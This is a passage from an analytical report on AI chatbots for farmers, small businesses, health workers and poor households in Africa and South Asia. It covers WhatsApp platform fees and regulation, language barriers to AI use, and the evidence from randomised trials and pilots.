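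Viamo recovers its costs largely from aid donors and charities, so its reach depends on their budgets. Deshpande reports that Viamo had platforms in 25 countries in 2024, and Viamo reports 20 active platforms for 2025, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. The US aid agency USAID, one of Viamo's clients and funders, closed in 2025.

### Meta's rules for chatbots on WhatsApp

The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that WhatsApp users could once put questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside the app. These companies connected through the WhatsApp Business Platform, which lets businesses link their own software to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced that it would shut them out from 15 January 2026, while its own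 assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

The new terms prohibit AI companies from using the platform when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function on offer, according to PPC Land. A shop can still use a language model to answer customers. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" what counts as primary, NDTV reports, so the status of farm and health advice services is uncertain. A clinic that books appointments and answers questions with a language model seems to be allowed. A charity whose only product is a chatbot for farmers' questions is harder to classify, because the chatbot covers a narrow subject but is the whole service.

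Regulators in Brazil, the EU and Türkiye intervened:

- **Brazil.** Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained in November 2025, and the competition authority, CADE, suspended the new terms on 12 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that Meta then announced a fee of 6.25 cents for each chatbot message from 11 March. Meta had argued, according to CADE, that chatbots could overload its infrastructure and that their developers did not need WhatsApp to compete. In April CADE ruled that the fee broke its order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied.
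- **The EU.** Meta readmitted chatbots in March, for a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban in practice. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it ordered Meta on 9 June to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.
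- **Türkiye.** The competition board decided on interim measures on 14 May, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026). Meta opened WhatsApp to chatbots there in October and does not charge them.

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, permits general-purpose assistants on the platform only where the law requires it, in Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. Meta stopped charging providers in the European countries on 13 May, almost four weeks before the Commission's order, but still lists charges for Brazil.

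No country in Africa or South Asia is on the list. A Kenyan or Bangladeshi who wants a general chatbot on WhatsApp has only Meta AI, and its usefulness depends on how well it handles her language. The Commission acted to protect competition in Europe, so its order doesn't directly help her. The ban probably hurts her more than it would have hurt a German user, who can easily install ChatGPT's own app.

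Organisations that Meta still allows on the platform could reply to users free of charge from November 2024, but since 1 October 2026 Meta has charged them for each reply after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number (Meta, *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*, 2026). Users' own messages remain free, and so do replies for up to seven days after a user arrives through a WhatsApp advertisement. The charge applies to replies from human staff as well as from other companies' AI. As a result, a German clinic pays for its replies above the monthly allowance, while the provider of a general assistant pays Meta nothing for the assistant's replies in Germany.

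The rate varies by country. Arise News' *Meta To Start Charging Businesses For WhatsApp Customer-Service Messages From October 1* (2026) put it at about one US cent per message in Nigeria, based on late-August rates, before Meta had published those for October. At that rate, a service with 10,000 users who each receive ten replies a month would pay about $1,000 a month, or ten cents a user. That is small next to a nurse's salary, but the charge per message is about nine times what Dalmia and colleagues paid for each GPT-5.4-mini turn on their Hindi enrolment line. Where a cheap model is good enough, delivering an answer can cost far more than generating it.

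Charities have heard widely different estimates of the extra cost. A South African sexual and mental health service with 10,000 monthly users expected to pay an extra $4,560 a month, or 46 cents a user, according to ICTworks. One organisation in India was unconcerned because its costs per participant would rise only from two cents to seven. The fee also gives organisations a reason to pack more into each message, since a long voice note costs the same as a short one. Farmers with little schooling already found spoken advice hard to follow, so longer messages could save money but leave them understanding less. ICTworks also raises the concern that people who answer when a user discloses abuse or a miscarriage would have a reason to end the conversation quickly.

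### How much of the gap is about language

These costs matter because language is not the only thing that keeps people from using AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, estimates that 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Language cannot account for all of that 11.4-point gap, because countries whose main language has little digital text also tend to be poorer and to have fewer people online.

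To isolate the part that language explains, they sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource, mainly by how much text exists in each on the web. They then used GPT-5 to pick one dominant language for each country from its entry in the CIA World Factbook. They counted a country as low-resource if its language was on neither the high nor the mid list. The share of people who use AI came from Microsoft's own usage data for 147 countries.

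Next they estimated each country's probability of being in the low-resource group from its income per head, access to electricity and the internet, and age structure. They used this probability to weight the countries in the other group. Under the standard formula, a country with a probability *p* gets the weight *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so one with a 50% chance counts 19 times as much as one with a 5% chance. Poor countries with better-supported languages therefore dominate the comparison, and a country like Norway has little effect.

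Finally, they fitted a regression to the weighted data, with the same four controls. It estimated that AI use in low-resource-language countries was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Roughly 10% of people there use AI, so the shortfall equals about 20% of current use (95% interval 4% to 38%). By this estimate, income, electricity, internet access and age would account for about four-fifths of the original gap.

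They checked this main estimate against three others:

| Method | Difference in AI use (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (the main estimate) | −2.07 | −3.76 to −0.38 |
| Weighting alone | −2.32 | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting combined with a model of AI use | −1.69 | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Ordinary regression, unweighted | −1.88 | −3.77 to 0.01 |

The last two intervals barely include zero. The four estimates are close together, but this is weaker support than it seems because they all use the same countries and usage data. The intervals are wide because, after weighting, the comparison group had only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

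The bigger problem is how Misra and colleagues sort countries. They class Kenya, Nigeria, Haiti, Mali, Chad and South Sudan as high-resource, presumably because GPT-5 took English or French as the dominant language, though most people in these countries speak something else at home. Zambia counts as low-resource even though its official language is English, as Nigeria's is. Indonesia is also in the low-resource group, although the paper names Indonesian as an example of a mid-resource language. If language does hold back use, putting Nigeria and Mali in the comparison group lowers that group's average and makes the effect look smaller. The weighting makes this worse because poor countries count most. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of sorting the countries gave similar or larger effects, which fits this explanation.

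Other problems could push the estimate either way. The controls leave out literacy and the price of data, which could differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to how well AI handles the language. Controlling for internet access could hide part of the effect, because people with little to read or watch in their own language have less reason to go online. Microsoft's usage data probably also exclude people who reach a chatbot through a phone hotline.

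The effect of language seems real but modest next to income and infrastructure, which is consistent with Mahler and colleagues' explanation of the gap in ChatGPT visits. Better language support could still achieve more than the estimated 2.1 points, which is an average across whole countries at their present level of phone ownership. Among people who already have a phone and a signal but speak only Chichewa, language could be the main obstacle.

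Misra and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was closing or widening. They estimated a shortfall of 1.2 points in 2024, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The change over time differed between the two groups by 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. One year is too short to detect a trend. Their conclusion that large new collections of text are the only solution is too strong, because pivot translation already partly works around the lack of data for languages like Swahili.

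### Ask Viamo Anything in Zambia

People can use Ask Viamo Anything without a smartphone, data or the ability to read, but they still need to know a major language, at least in its first Zambian version. The service therefore offers a chance to see whom phone access reaches when language is still a barrier.

In Zambia, MTN customers can dial 667 to reach an information line run by Viamo. They use the keypad to move through menus and hear recordings on news, health, farming and other subjects. About 3 million people called the line between 2015 and 2024, and 50,000 to 70,000 used it in an average month of 2024. In May 2023 Viamo added the chatbot to the menu. Callers who choose it hear an explanation with sample questions, then can ask about anything and follow up on the answers, which ChatGPT writes in simple language. The average wait was three seconds, shorter than the farm-advice teams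 achieved, probably in part because the service is in English and needs no translation.

Viamo invited the first users by text message. They were experienced callers, but many did not know what to do with an open question and sent empty recordings. The number of questions rose once Viamo added examples of what to ask.

Viamo reports that people who used the chatbot in the pilot made an average of 5 calls to the 667 line and heard 9 messages in the 20 weeks before the launch, compared with 25 calls and 40 messages in the 20 weeks after it. Deshpande describes this as more frequent and deeper engagement. Engagement was more frequent, but messages per call fell from 1.8 to 1.6, so all of the increase in messages came from more calls. At five or six calls a month, the average user stayed well under the limit of ten free calls, though some heavy users may have hit it.

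The comparison shows that the service worked well enough for these callers to keep coming back, and that they were willing to talk to a machine. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the whole increase. Viamo chose people who preferred English and had used the line often. Choosing frequent callers should, if anything, have lowered the later average, because people picked after an unusually busy spell tend to call less afterwards. But the averages seem to cover only those who tried the chatbot, which would raise the later average by leaving out callers who had lost interest in the line.

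An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Viamo had invited 1,000 people who each made 5 calls before the launch. If 300 tried the chatbot and went up to 25 calls, while the other 700 fell to 3, the average for everyone invited would be 9.6. That is nearly double the earlier figure, but far less than the fivefold increase among those who tried the chatbot.

The text-message invitations alone could have prompted extra calls, as could curiosity about something new. The season also changed. The period before the launch fell largely in the rains and the period after it mostly in the dry months, when farmers have different questions. Viamo could have accounted for all of this by inviting a random subset of the eligible callers. If the uninvited group had gone from 5 calls to 12 over the same weeks, for example, only 13 of the 20 extra calls would have been due to the chatbot.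 Deshpande suggests comparing callers with and without the service as a next step, and later trials in Tanzania did assign people at random. Call counts, however accurate, also don't measure whether the answers were right or whether they helped anyone.

It is also hard to generalise from these users to Zambians as a whole. Only about 2% of the population speak English as a first language. Many more learned it at school, so the potential audience is larger, but it leans towards people with more education. In a small sample of daily users, 37% were under 18 and another 41% were between 18 and 24. Health was the most common subject, at 23% of the questions GSMA analysed, but 21% were about education and only 7% about farming. Many of the people GSMA interviewed used the service for school or work, or planned to. It looks more like a homework helper for students with basic phones than a service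 for farmers who cannot read.

Women made up 59% of the chatbot's users but 66.2% of callers to the 667 line as a whole, so the chatbot attracted a smaller share of women than the recordings did. The requirement for English could explain the difference if fewer of the women speak it well. The two figures also cover different periods and rely on what callers told Viamo about themselves. Deshpande takes the 59% as a sign that the chatbot offers women more than traditional information services do. The comparison with the whole line doesn't support this, but there is some evidence that women valued the chatbot, since they used it more often than men and were more likely to ask follow-up questions.

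By January 2025 about 36,000 people had asked the chatbot some 614,000 questions, or about 17 each. These users were roughly one in 550 of Zambia's 20 million or so people. Viamo limited the service to selected callers until November 2024, when it opened the option to everyone on the 667 line, so the number of users could have grown a good deal since January. Viamo has also started pilots in French in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and in Urdu in Pakistan. Both languages have decent speech tools and the models handle them well, so these pilots mainly add speakers who cannot read or have no internet. Speakers of Bemba or Chichewa will have to wait for speech recognition good enough to use over a phone line.

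## What farmers, traders and households gain by asking directly

Like the callers in Zambia, users of other services have kept coming back with questions. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries, about 20 each, on Digital Green's advice service. In a pilot in rural Rwanda, 832 people sent a chatbot 21,000 messages in about six months, about 25 each. As in Zambia, these counts don't show whether anyone is better off. In the Kenyan trial described below, owners of weaker businesses sent the chatbot slightly more messages than owners of stronger ones, but earned less than they would have without it.

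60 Decibels also asked the AIEP users it surveyed how likely they were to recommend the services, on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score is the share who answer 9 or 10 minus the share who answer 6 or less. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* reports that the services averaged about 60, compared with 26 for digital farm services in Kenya generally and 40 in Bihar, and that women gave higher scores than men.

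Users can say whether they liked the advice, but they have trouble judging how much it helped them. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which an agricultural officer checks the chatbot's draft answers. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed estimated that the service had saved most of their crops, and the paper treats this as proof of a direct effect on their livelihoods. But a farmer who sprays her maize and keeps it cannot know how much she would have lost without spraying. A survey of current users also misses those who gave up on the service.

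A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison by choosing at random which people or villages get a service. These trials need many participants because harvests and incomes vary for many reasons, and farm trials must run for at least a season. Few results from chatbot trials are available so far.

### A GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to cyber cafés. They started recruiting through Facebook advertisements in May 2023 and surveyed the owners three times before the trial began. Half the owners then got free use of a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other half got a business guide written for small firms in developing countries, which is closer to the help they could otherwise have found.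 Only one of the 640 mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business. The researchers surveyed both groups four more times over the next two months, and 97% of owners completed every round.

The assistant had instructions to advise small Kenyan firms, so it would suggest raising money through a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of from venture capitalists. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to get more detail on one. Of the 322 owners with access, 275 used it at least once.

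Otis and colleagues combined revenue and profits into one index and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the businesses differed from one another. They found no clear average effect. The estimate was 0.05 or −0.01 standard deviations, depending on how they trimmed extreme values, and both intervals included zero. They had also planned in advance to compare businesses that started below the median with those that started above it, and there the results split:

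| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the 2024 working paper (standard deviations) | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| 95% interval | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Change in revenue or profit, working paper | About 8% worse | About 15% better |
| Change, published version | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better |

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a gap between the two groups of just over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the working paper. The evidence that weaker businesses lost is better than the evidence that stronger ones gained, since only the interval for the losses excludes zero. The losses were small in money, since a 10% fall is only $1.50 for businesses near the bottom of the sample, which made about $15 a month in profit. A 15% rise is $51 for those near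 the top, which made about $340.

In earlier experiments with office work, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most from AI. Otis and colleagues think the results differ because shop owners had to decide more for themselves. In the office experiments, researchers set the task, such as answering a customer, and the AI's suggestions were mostly useful. A shop owner has to work out what to ask and which of two dozen suggestions to try.

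The two groups' chat records were similar. Weaker owners sent 18.6 messages on average and stronger ones 15.5, a difference that could easily be chance, and both asked about the same subjects. Software trained to tell weak owners from strong ones did no better than guessing, whether it used their questions or the answers they received. The groups did differ in the changes they described making. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners were more likely to credit the AI and described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

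A discount could hurt a trader's profits. If she buys soap at 80 shillings a bar and sells it at 100, she earns 20 on each. A 10% discount leaves her 10, so she has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to whether an owner had the judgement to pick good advice. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the split itself. Nobody measured judgement directly, the researchers analysed the texts after seeing the results, and the interval on the 12-point rise runs from about 1 to 23. Lack of money could have produced much the same pattern, because weaker businesses also tend to have less cash, and an owner without savings can cut her prices right away but cannot buy equipment to rent out.

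GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models are far more capable. A newer adviser could ask about the trader's margins before suggesting a discount, or recommend one change instead of listing five. This might help weaker owners most, because it would do the part they found hard, but it would also leave them more exposed to bad recommendations. The trial can't show whether either would happen. The median owner in it was 26, had a college degree, and used a smartphone to read and write messages, so its participants were also not the people whom text chatbots leave out.

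### What voice services have done for harvests

The best evidence that phone advice raises harvests comes from a service with human experts. Ama Krushi, in the Indian state of Odisha, phones farmers every week with recorded advice adjusted to the weather and local pests. Farmers can also record questions on a hotline, and an agronomist sends back a recorded answer within 48 hours. They don't need internet access or the ability to read. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) evaluated the service by randomising access among 13,675 rice farmers.

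Precision Development (PxD), the nonprofit that set up Ama Krushi with the state government, summarises the results for the main growing seasons of 2021 and 2022 in *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025). One of PxD's founders helped run the evaluation.

- **Yield and harvest.** Farmers with access got 1.7% more rice per hectare and 4.1% more rice in total, so they probably also harvested slightly more land. The extra rice came to about 100 kg per farmer, worth $39 at shop prices.
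- **Severe losses.** In 2022, about a fifth of farmers without the service lost more than half their crop. Access cut such losses by 10%, which would spare about two farmers in every hundred.
- **Weather.** Where heavy rain submerged fields in 2021, access raised the harvest by 9.4%. It made no difference where the Mahanadi river flooded in 2022.
- **Profit.** In the areas with heavy rain, profits rose by $26 to $39 per farmer, but they varied so much that this could be chance.

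These figures come from farmers' own reports, but the team used satellite images to check that the two groups were not reporting their harvests differently. PxD counted an effect as significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. The averages cover everyone offered the service, including those who ignored it, so they already reflect how likely the service was to reach people. Most households relied on a basic phone.

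A chatbot could answer farmers' questions in seconds, while Ama Krushi took up to two days. But a chatbot might still do less good, because Ama Krushi also calls farmers without being asked. Farmers received 45 to 50 calls a season and listened to most of the content in about ten of them. A farmer who doesn't know that a pest has reached the next village won't phone to ask about it. The trial offered the weekly calls and the hotline together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from farmers' own questions.

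Recorded lessons can also change what farmers do. In a trial in 80 villages in southern Mali, described by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, seven phone lessons in Bambara over six weeks increased farmers' knowledge, confidence and use of practices such as composting and mulching. But Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* mentions text-message advice in India and video lessons in Burkina Faso as early examples with limited effects. It also cites an average cost of $1.75 per farmer per year across 15 climate advice services. At that cost, a service can be worth running even if it raises harvests by only a few percent.

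Some forecasts for AI are much higher. *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？* (钱 2026), a Chinese report on a new farming app for Kenya, quotes Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation, who expects AI to raise productivity by 15% and incomes by up to 25%. He estimates this would be worth $160 to $170 a season to an African farmer, about four times the value of the extra rice in Odisha. Nobody has yet shown in a trial that chatbots are that much better than a hotline with agronomists, though they may be.

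### Trials that have yet to report

Researchers are now testing Farmer.Chat in two countries. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes a trial with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The villages are split into four groups of 150. In the first group, farmers get help installing the app and advice on how to ask questions. In the second, they watch a short video of a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions. The third group gets both, and the fourth gets neither. The researchers assign whole villages to each group because neighbours share advice, which would make it hard to compare farmers within the same village. The trial covers two seasons and runs until March 2027.

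The Ethiopian trial tests whether farmers need to use the app themselves. In *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, Abate et al. (2026) divide 317 villages in the Oromia region into three groups. In the first, government farm advisers learn to use the app. In the second, the advisers also encourage farmers with mobile phones to install it. The third gets neither. If harvests rise equally in the first two groups, training the advisers may be enough.

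The trial can reliably detect only large gains in income. It has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in farm revenue of about 21%, five times the harvest gain in Odisha. By a standard calculation, it would miss a 4% rise about nine times in ten, so finding no significant effect on revenue in 2028 would not mean that the app was useless. It has a better chance of detecting changes in farming practices. The registration lists the smallest detectable rise in fertiliser use as 3.5 percentage points, but this looks like a mistake, because its own figure of 0.17 standard deviations equals about 8.5 points for a practice that 45% of farmers already follow.

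In Tanzania, the phone chatbot Ask Viamo Anything answers questions in Swahili. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) assigned 3,000 people who ran or wanted to start a small business to four equal groups. The first group could call the chatbot for free five times a month, the second got recorded lessons on credit and mobile payments, the third got both, and the fourth got neither. The calls ended in July 2026.

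Two things will limit what this trial can show. Only 1,757 of the 3,000 participants agreed to a follow-up interview, and the researchers aimed to complete 1,200. Agreement was about equal across the groups, so the comparison should be fair, but the results will cover only people willing to be interviewed. The group with both services also had trouble reaching the chatbot because of its place in the phone menu, so the researchers made the chatbot-only group their main test.

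Their main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge, and confidence in solving business problems, and income is an exploratory outcome. They expect the chatbot to improve confidence the most. The Kenyan results are a reason to interpret a rise in confidence cautiously, because the owners who lost money there had been willing to act on the advice.

*Bridging the AI Divide*, from the Bangladeshi research institute BIGD, describes a second Tanzanian study, on getting women to start using the service. BIGD reports that 24% of Tanzanian women have mobile internet, compared with 37% of men. The study assigns 3,750 women who already use the phone platform to five groups. Four receive messages promoting the chatbot, either for health or for earning a living, with or without encouragement to refer friends. The fifth receives no messages. The study should show which message gets women to call, but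 it will provide less evidence of what they gain from calling.

The clearest test of voice itself is in Mumbai, where Jalota and Moshfegh (2026), in *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India*, planned four groups of about 1,000 women each. The first gets nothing, the second gets health messages, the third gets the messages and a text chatbot on WhatsApp, and the fourth gets both plus a voice agent that can phone the women. The outcomes include whether the women seek care, and the researchers hope to test for anaemia. Comparing the last two groups shows what the voice agent adds to text. But the agent also calls women who haven't contacted it, so any gain could come from the reminder as much as from speech. All the women need a phone with WhatsApp, which rules out many of those who would benefit most from voice.

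None of these trials has posted results.

| Trial | Participants | What the groups receive | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer.Chat, Kenya | 3,000 farmers in 600 villages | App, video, both or neither | March 2027 |
| Farmer.Chat, Ethiopia | 2,600 households in 317 villages | App for advisers, app for advisers and farmers, or neither | January 2028 |
| Phone chatbot, Tanzania | 3,000 self-employed people | Chatbot, recorded lessons, both or neither | December 2026 |
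| Phone chatbot, Tanzania | 3,750 women | Four kinds of promotion, or none | Ongoing |
| Health chatbot, Mumbai | About 4,000 women | Messages, messages and text chatbot, all of these and voice, or nothing | September 2026 |

Smaller pilots reach people most of these trials leave out. *AI Saathi*, from the randomised-trial network J-PAL, describes a voice assistant in Urdu and Punjabi for women traders in rural Pakistan, designed for use without reading. The pilot has 200 women in four groups of 50, which is enough to show whether they use the assistant but too few to detect any but very large effects on profit.

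### What Rwandan households asked

GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes the Rwandan pilot, in which the charity offered 832 people in extreme poverty a chatbot based on ChatGPT alongside a cash payment of about $1,000 to spend as they liked. They could ask the chatbot anything. As GiveDirectly expected, they asked about the payments and about business, but they also asked about market prices, quarrels with a spouse, and why a child coughed at night.

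They used it more late in the evening, when the farm work was done and the children were asleep. Training sessions and advisers' visits take place during the day, and a health worker or legal aid office may be hours away at any time. At ten at night there is often nobody else to ask, so a correct answer is worth a lot under the gain formula.

It is less clear whether the answers were correct. GiveDirectly found that the leading models' Kinyarwanda was inconsistent and often poor. Recipients who read little found it natural to ask by voice note, but the voice function was slow and unreliable. The chatbot also had far more information about the capital, Kigali, than about the villages where recipients lived, and its answers about local markets and services were less useful in more remote places. A better speech model would not fix this last problem, because someone has to collect local prices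 and clinic opening hours and keep them up to date.

The pilot measured use and held group discussions, so it can't show that the chatbot improved anyone's health or income. GiveDirectly says recipients told it they wished they'd had the chatbot earlier. It plans to first compare different instructions for the chatbot, then compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot. The second comparison will show what a chatbot adds for someone who has just received $1,000. Most people who ask a chatbot for business advice don't have that money, and measuring the gain for them would require another group that gets the chatbot but no cash.

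### Who gains within a village

Human advice goes mostly to better-placed farmers. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, reports that government advisers in India reach about 10% of farm households and are 22 times as likely to reach large farmers as those with less than a hectare. Women and farmers in remote or dry areas also get less advice. Many farmers without an adviser ask the shop that sells seed and pesticide, which profits from what it recommends. A chatbot that reached everyone equally would therefore help the smallest farmers most, because their other sources of advice are the worst.

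These chatbots don't reach all farmers equally. Collis told 钱 that in some places where his team works, about 60% of the farming population still use basic phones, and usually only better-off farmers and farm advisers own smartphones. The AIEP users whom 60 Decibels surveyed were also better educated than most smallholders.

Many AIEP users passed the advice on to other farmers, and most Ama Krushi farmers said they did too. Farmer.Chat's Kenyan service builds on this sharing. Its 8,805 users in 2024 included government advisers and "lead farmers", each of whom supports 15 to 30 others. A farmer without a smartphone may gain through a neighbour who has one, but she hears only the answers to questions the neighbour thought to ask, and she may not want to ask him about a miscarriage or a debt.

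The evidence on women is mixed but not discouraging. Women rated the AIEP services more highly than men did, and the Kenyan business trial found no difference in effect between the sexes. According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, early tests of Farmer.Chat in India and Kenya suggest that women do better when sign-up is simple and another user introduces them to it, and that voice matters most to farmers with little schooling. Learning to use a voice chatbot seems to be a much smaller obstacle than getting access to a phone. Collis describes a group of women beekeepers in Bihar who at first didn't know they had to hold down a button to speak, but ten minutes later were competing to ask questions.

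People who reach a service don't all gain equally either. In the Kenyan trial, everyone had the same phone app, asked similar questions and got similar answers, yet the gap between weaker and stronger businesses grew. If the same happens on a farm hotline, equal access could leave a village more unequal. Farm advice may widen gaps less, because "spray within three days" leaves less room for choice than "attract more customers". The Farmer.Chat trials could test this by comparing gains among farmers who started with low and high incomes.

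### When the answer is wrong

Farm Vaidya, an Indian company, has built a voice agent that answers farmers' questions in Telugu by phone. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, by Babu and the company's head, Ramadugo, reports that during development the agent sometimes gave wrong doses or incomplete answers, or failed to ask an essential question first. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, warns that a bad recommendation can harm the crop, put a farmer's health at risk or lead her to break the law, for example on pesticide use.

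A farmer who can't read the label to check a recommended pesticide dose can ask a neighbour, or the shopkeeper, who may prefer to sell her more. Even a correct dose is harder for her to use. Some Ama Krushi farmers wrote down the pesticide advice as they listened and took their notes to the shop, but someone who can't write has to remember the product's name and the amount.

The risk is larger when advice concerns money that a household will get only once. A reader of GiveDirectly's post asked a commercial chatbot, Claude Sonnet, "What business has quick profits". It suggested poultry, with starting costs of 1 to 2.5 million Rwandan francs, roughly $700 to $1,700. The low end would use most of a $1,000 payment, and the high end exceeds it. The reader pointed out that the advice could be a huge liability without disease treatment, housing and protection from theft. The answer would probably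 have passed a test of factual accuracy, because nothing in it was false. The discounts in Kenya were similar advice, reasonable in general but wrong for many of the people who took it.

Developers can reduce the harm in several ways. Farm Vaidya limited its agent to official farming advice and had it ask follow-up questions before answering. GiveDirectly tested questions likely to go wrong, and its chatbot refers people who ask them to a call centre. In Ghana, farmers said they trusted a recommendation much more when they knew an officer had checked it. Checking every answer takes staff time and delays the reply, and farm advisers are already scarce, so a service might check only the answers that could do most damage, such as those about doses and large purchases.

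### When the answer is right but the money is missing

Pethe gives the example of a Kenyan farmer who asks a chatbot in Kikuyu about her maize and sends a photo of the leaves. The chatbot correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that ruins maize across Africa, but recommends a spray she cannot afford, so she gains almost nothing even though the technology worked. In the AIEP survey, half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or supplies.

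A better chatbot could recover part of this loss by asking what she can spend and suggesting something cheaper, such as picking the caterpillars off by hand. Some refusals are sensible even when the advice is good on average. Suppose fertiliser costs $50 and adds $100 of maize in a good year but only $20 in a bad one, and one year in four is bad. The average profit is $30, but a household that would go hungry if it lost $30 in a bad year has good reason not to buy. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria, which tests whether farmers decide better when an AI adviser explains how much the returns to fertiliser vary. For some of them, a better decision might be to buy less fertiliser.

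A larger harvest also helps only if the farmer can eat it or sell it at a decent price. Rice farmers in the Odisha trial sold just 35% of their harvest, so their households probably ate much of the gain. Vota (2026), in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?*, argues that digital tools have raised farm incomes when they brought in a second buyer to compete with the first on price. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), about the Nigerian service Crop2Cash, finds that farmers value digital advice more for help with selling than for help with growing. A chatbot can tell a farmer what maize sells for in the next town, but this helps her little if only one trader comes to her farm to buy.

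J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot that gives farmers AI advice and coordinates them with "agripreneurs", local people who sell farm supplies and services. The pilot runs until January 2027 and compares this combination with business as usual. The full trial that follows will add a group that gets only the advice, which should show how much of the benefit depends on having someone nearby to buy from.

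## What patients gain when a health worker asks for them

Someone who cannot use a chatbot may still benefit if a trained person uses one for them. For example, a mother describes her child's fever to a health worker in the language they share. The worker types the symptoms into a chatbot, reads the reply, decides whether it makes sense and tells the mother what to do. The mother doesn't need a phone, mobile data or the ability to read. If the worker writes English, the service doesn't need speech recognition or translation software either, so it avoids the errors that build up on a farm hotline.

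These workers vary in training. Rwanda's community health workers have little formal clinical education and treat a short list of common conditions. Nigeria's community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma, and in rural areas they may be the only staff a patient sees. Kenya's clinical officers also train for three years and see patients on their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 across the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Kenya. The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. If mistakes in care cause many of those deaths, better advice for health workers could save more lives than advice for people who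 never see a health worker.

### How good the answers are

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases over three weeks. Nurses kept 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Junior doctors and senior nurses answered the questions as if they were running an advice line, and five language models answered them too. Six senior doctors then graded the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

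In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Across both languages, Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher per criterion than the junior doctors. The doctors wrote short answers, which scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. The gap probably overstates how much worse a doctor on the phone would be, because the doctors were paid $5.43 per written answer and had little reason to write long ones, and a health worker on a real advice line could ask follow-up questions.

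The panel graded 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. One model, Meditron, produced nothing usable in that language. The other four scored 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. This is hard to reconcile with GiveDirectly's experience that the leading models' Kinyarwanda was often poor. Perhaps doctors who grade mostly medical content forgive clumsy wording that would confuse a villager. Kinyarwanda answers used about 30% more tokens and cost 0.44 cents each, compared with 0.35 for English ones, a much smaller penalty than the fivefold one Song and colleagues warn of.

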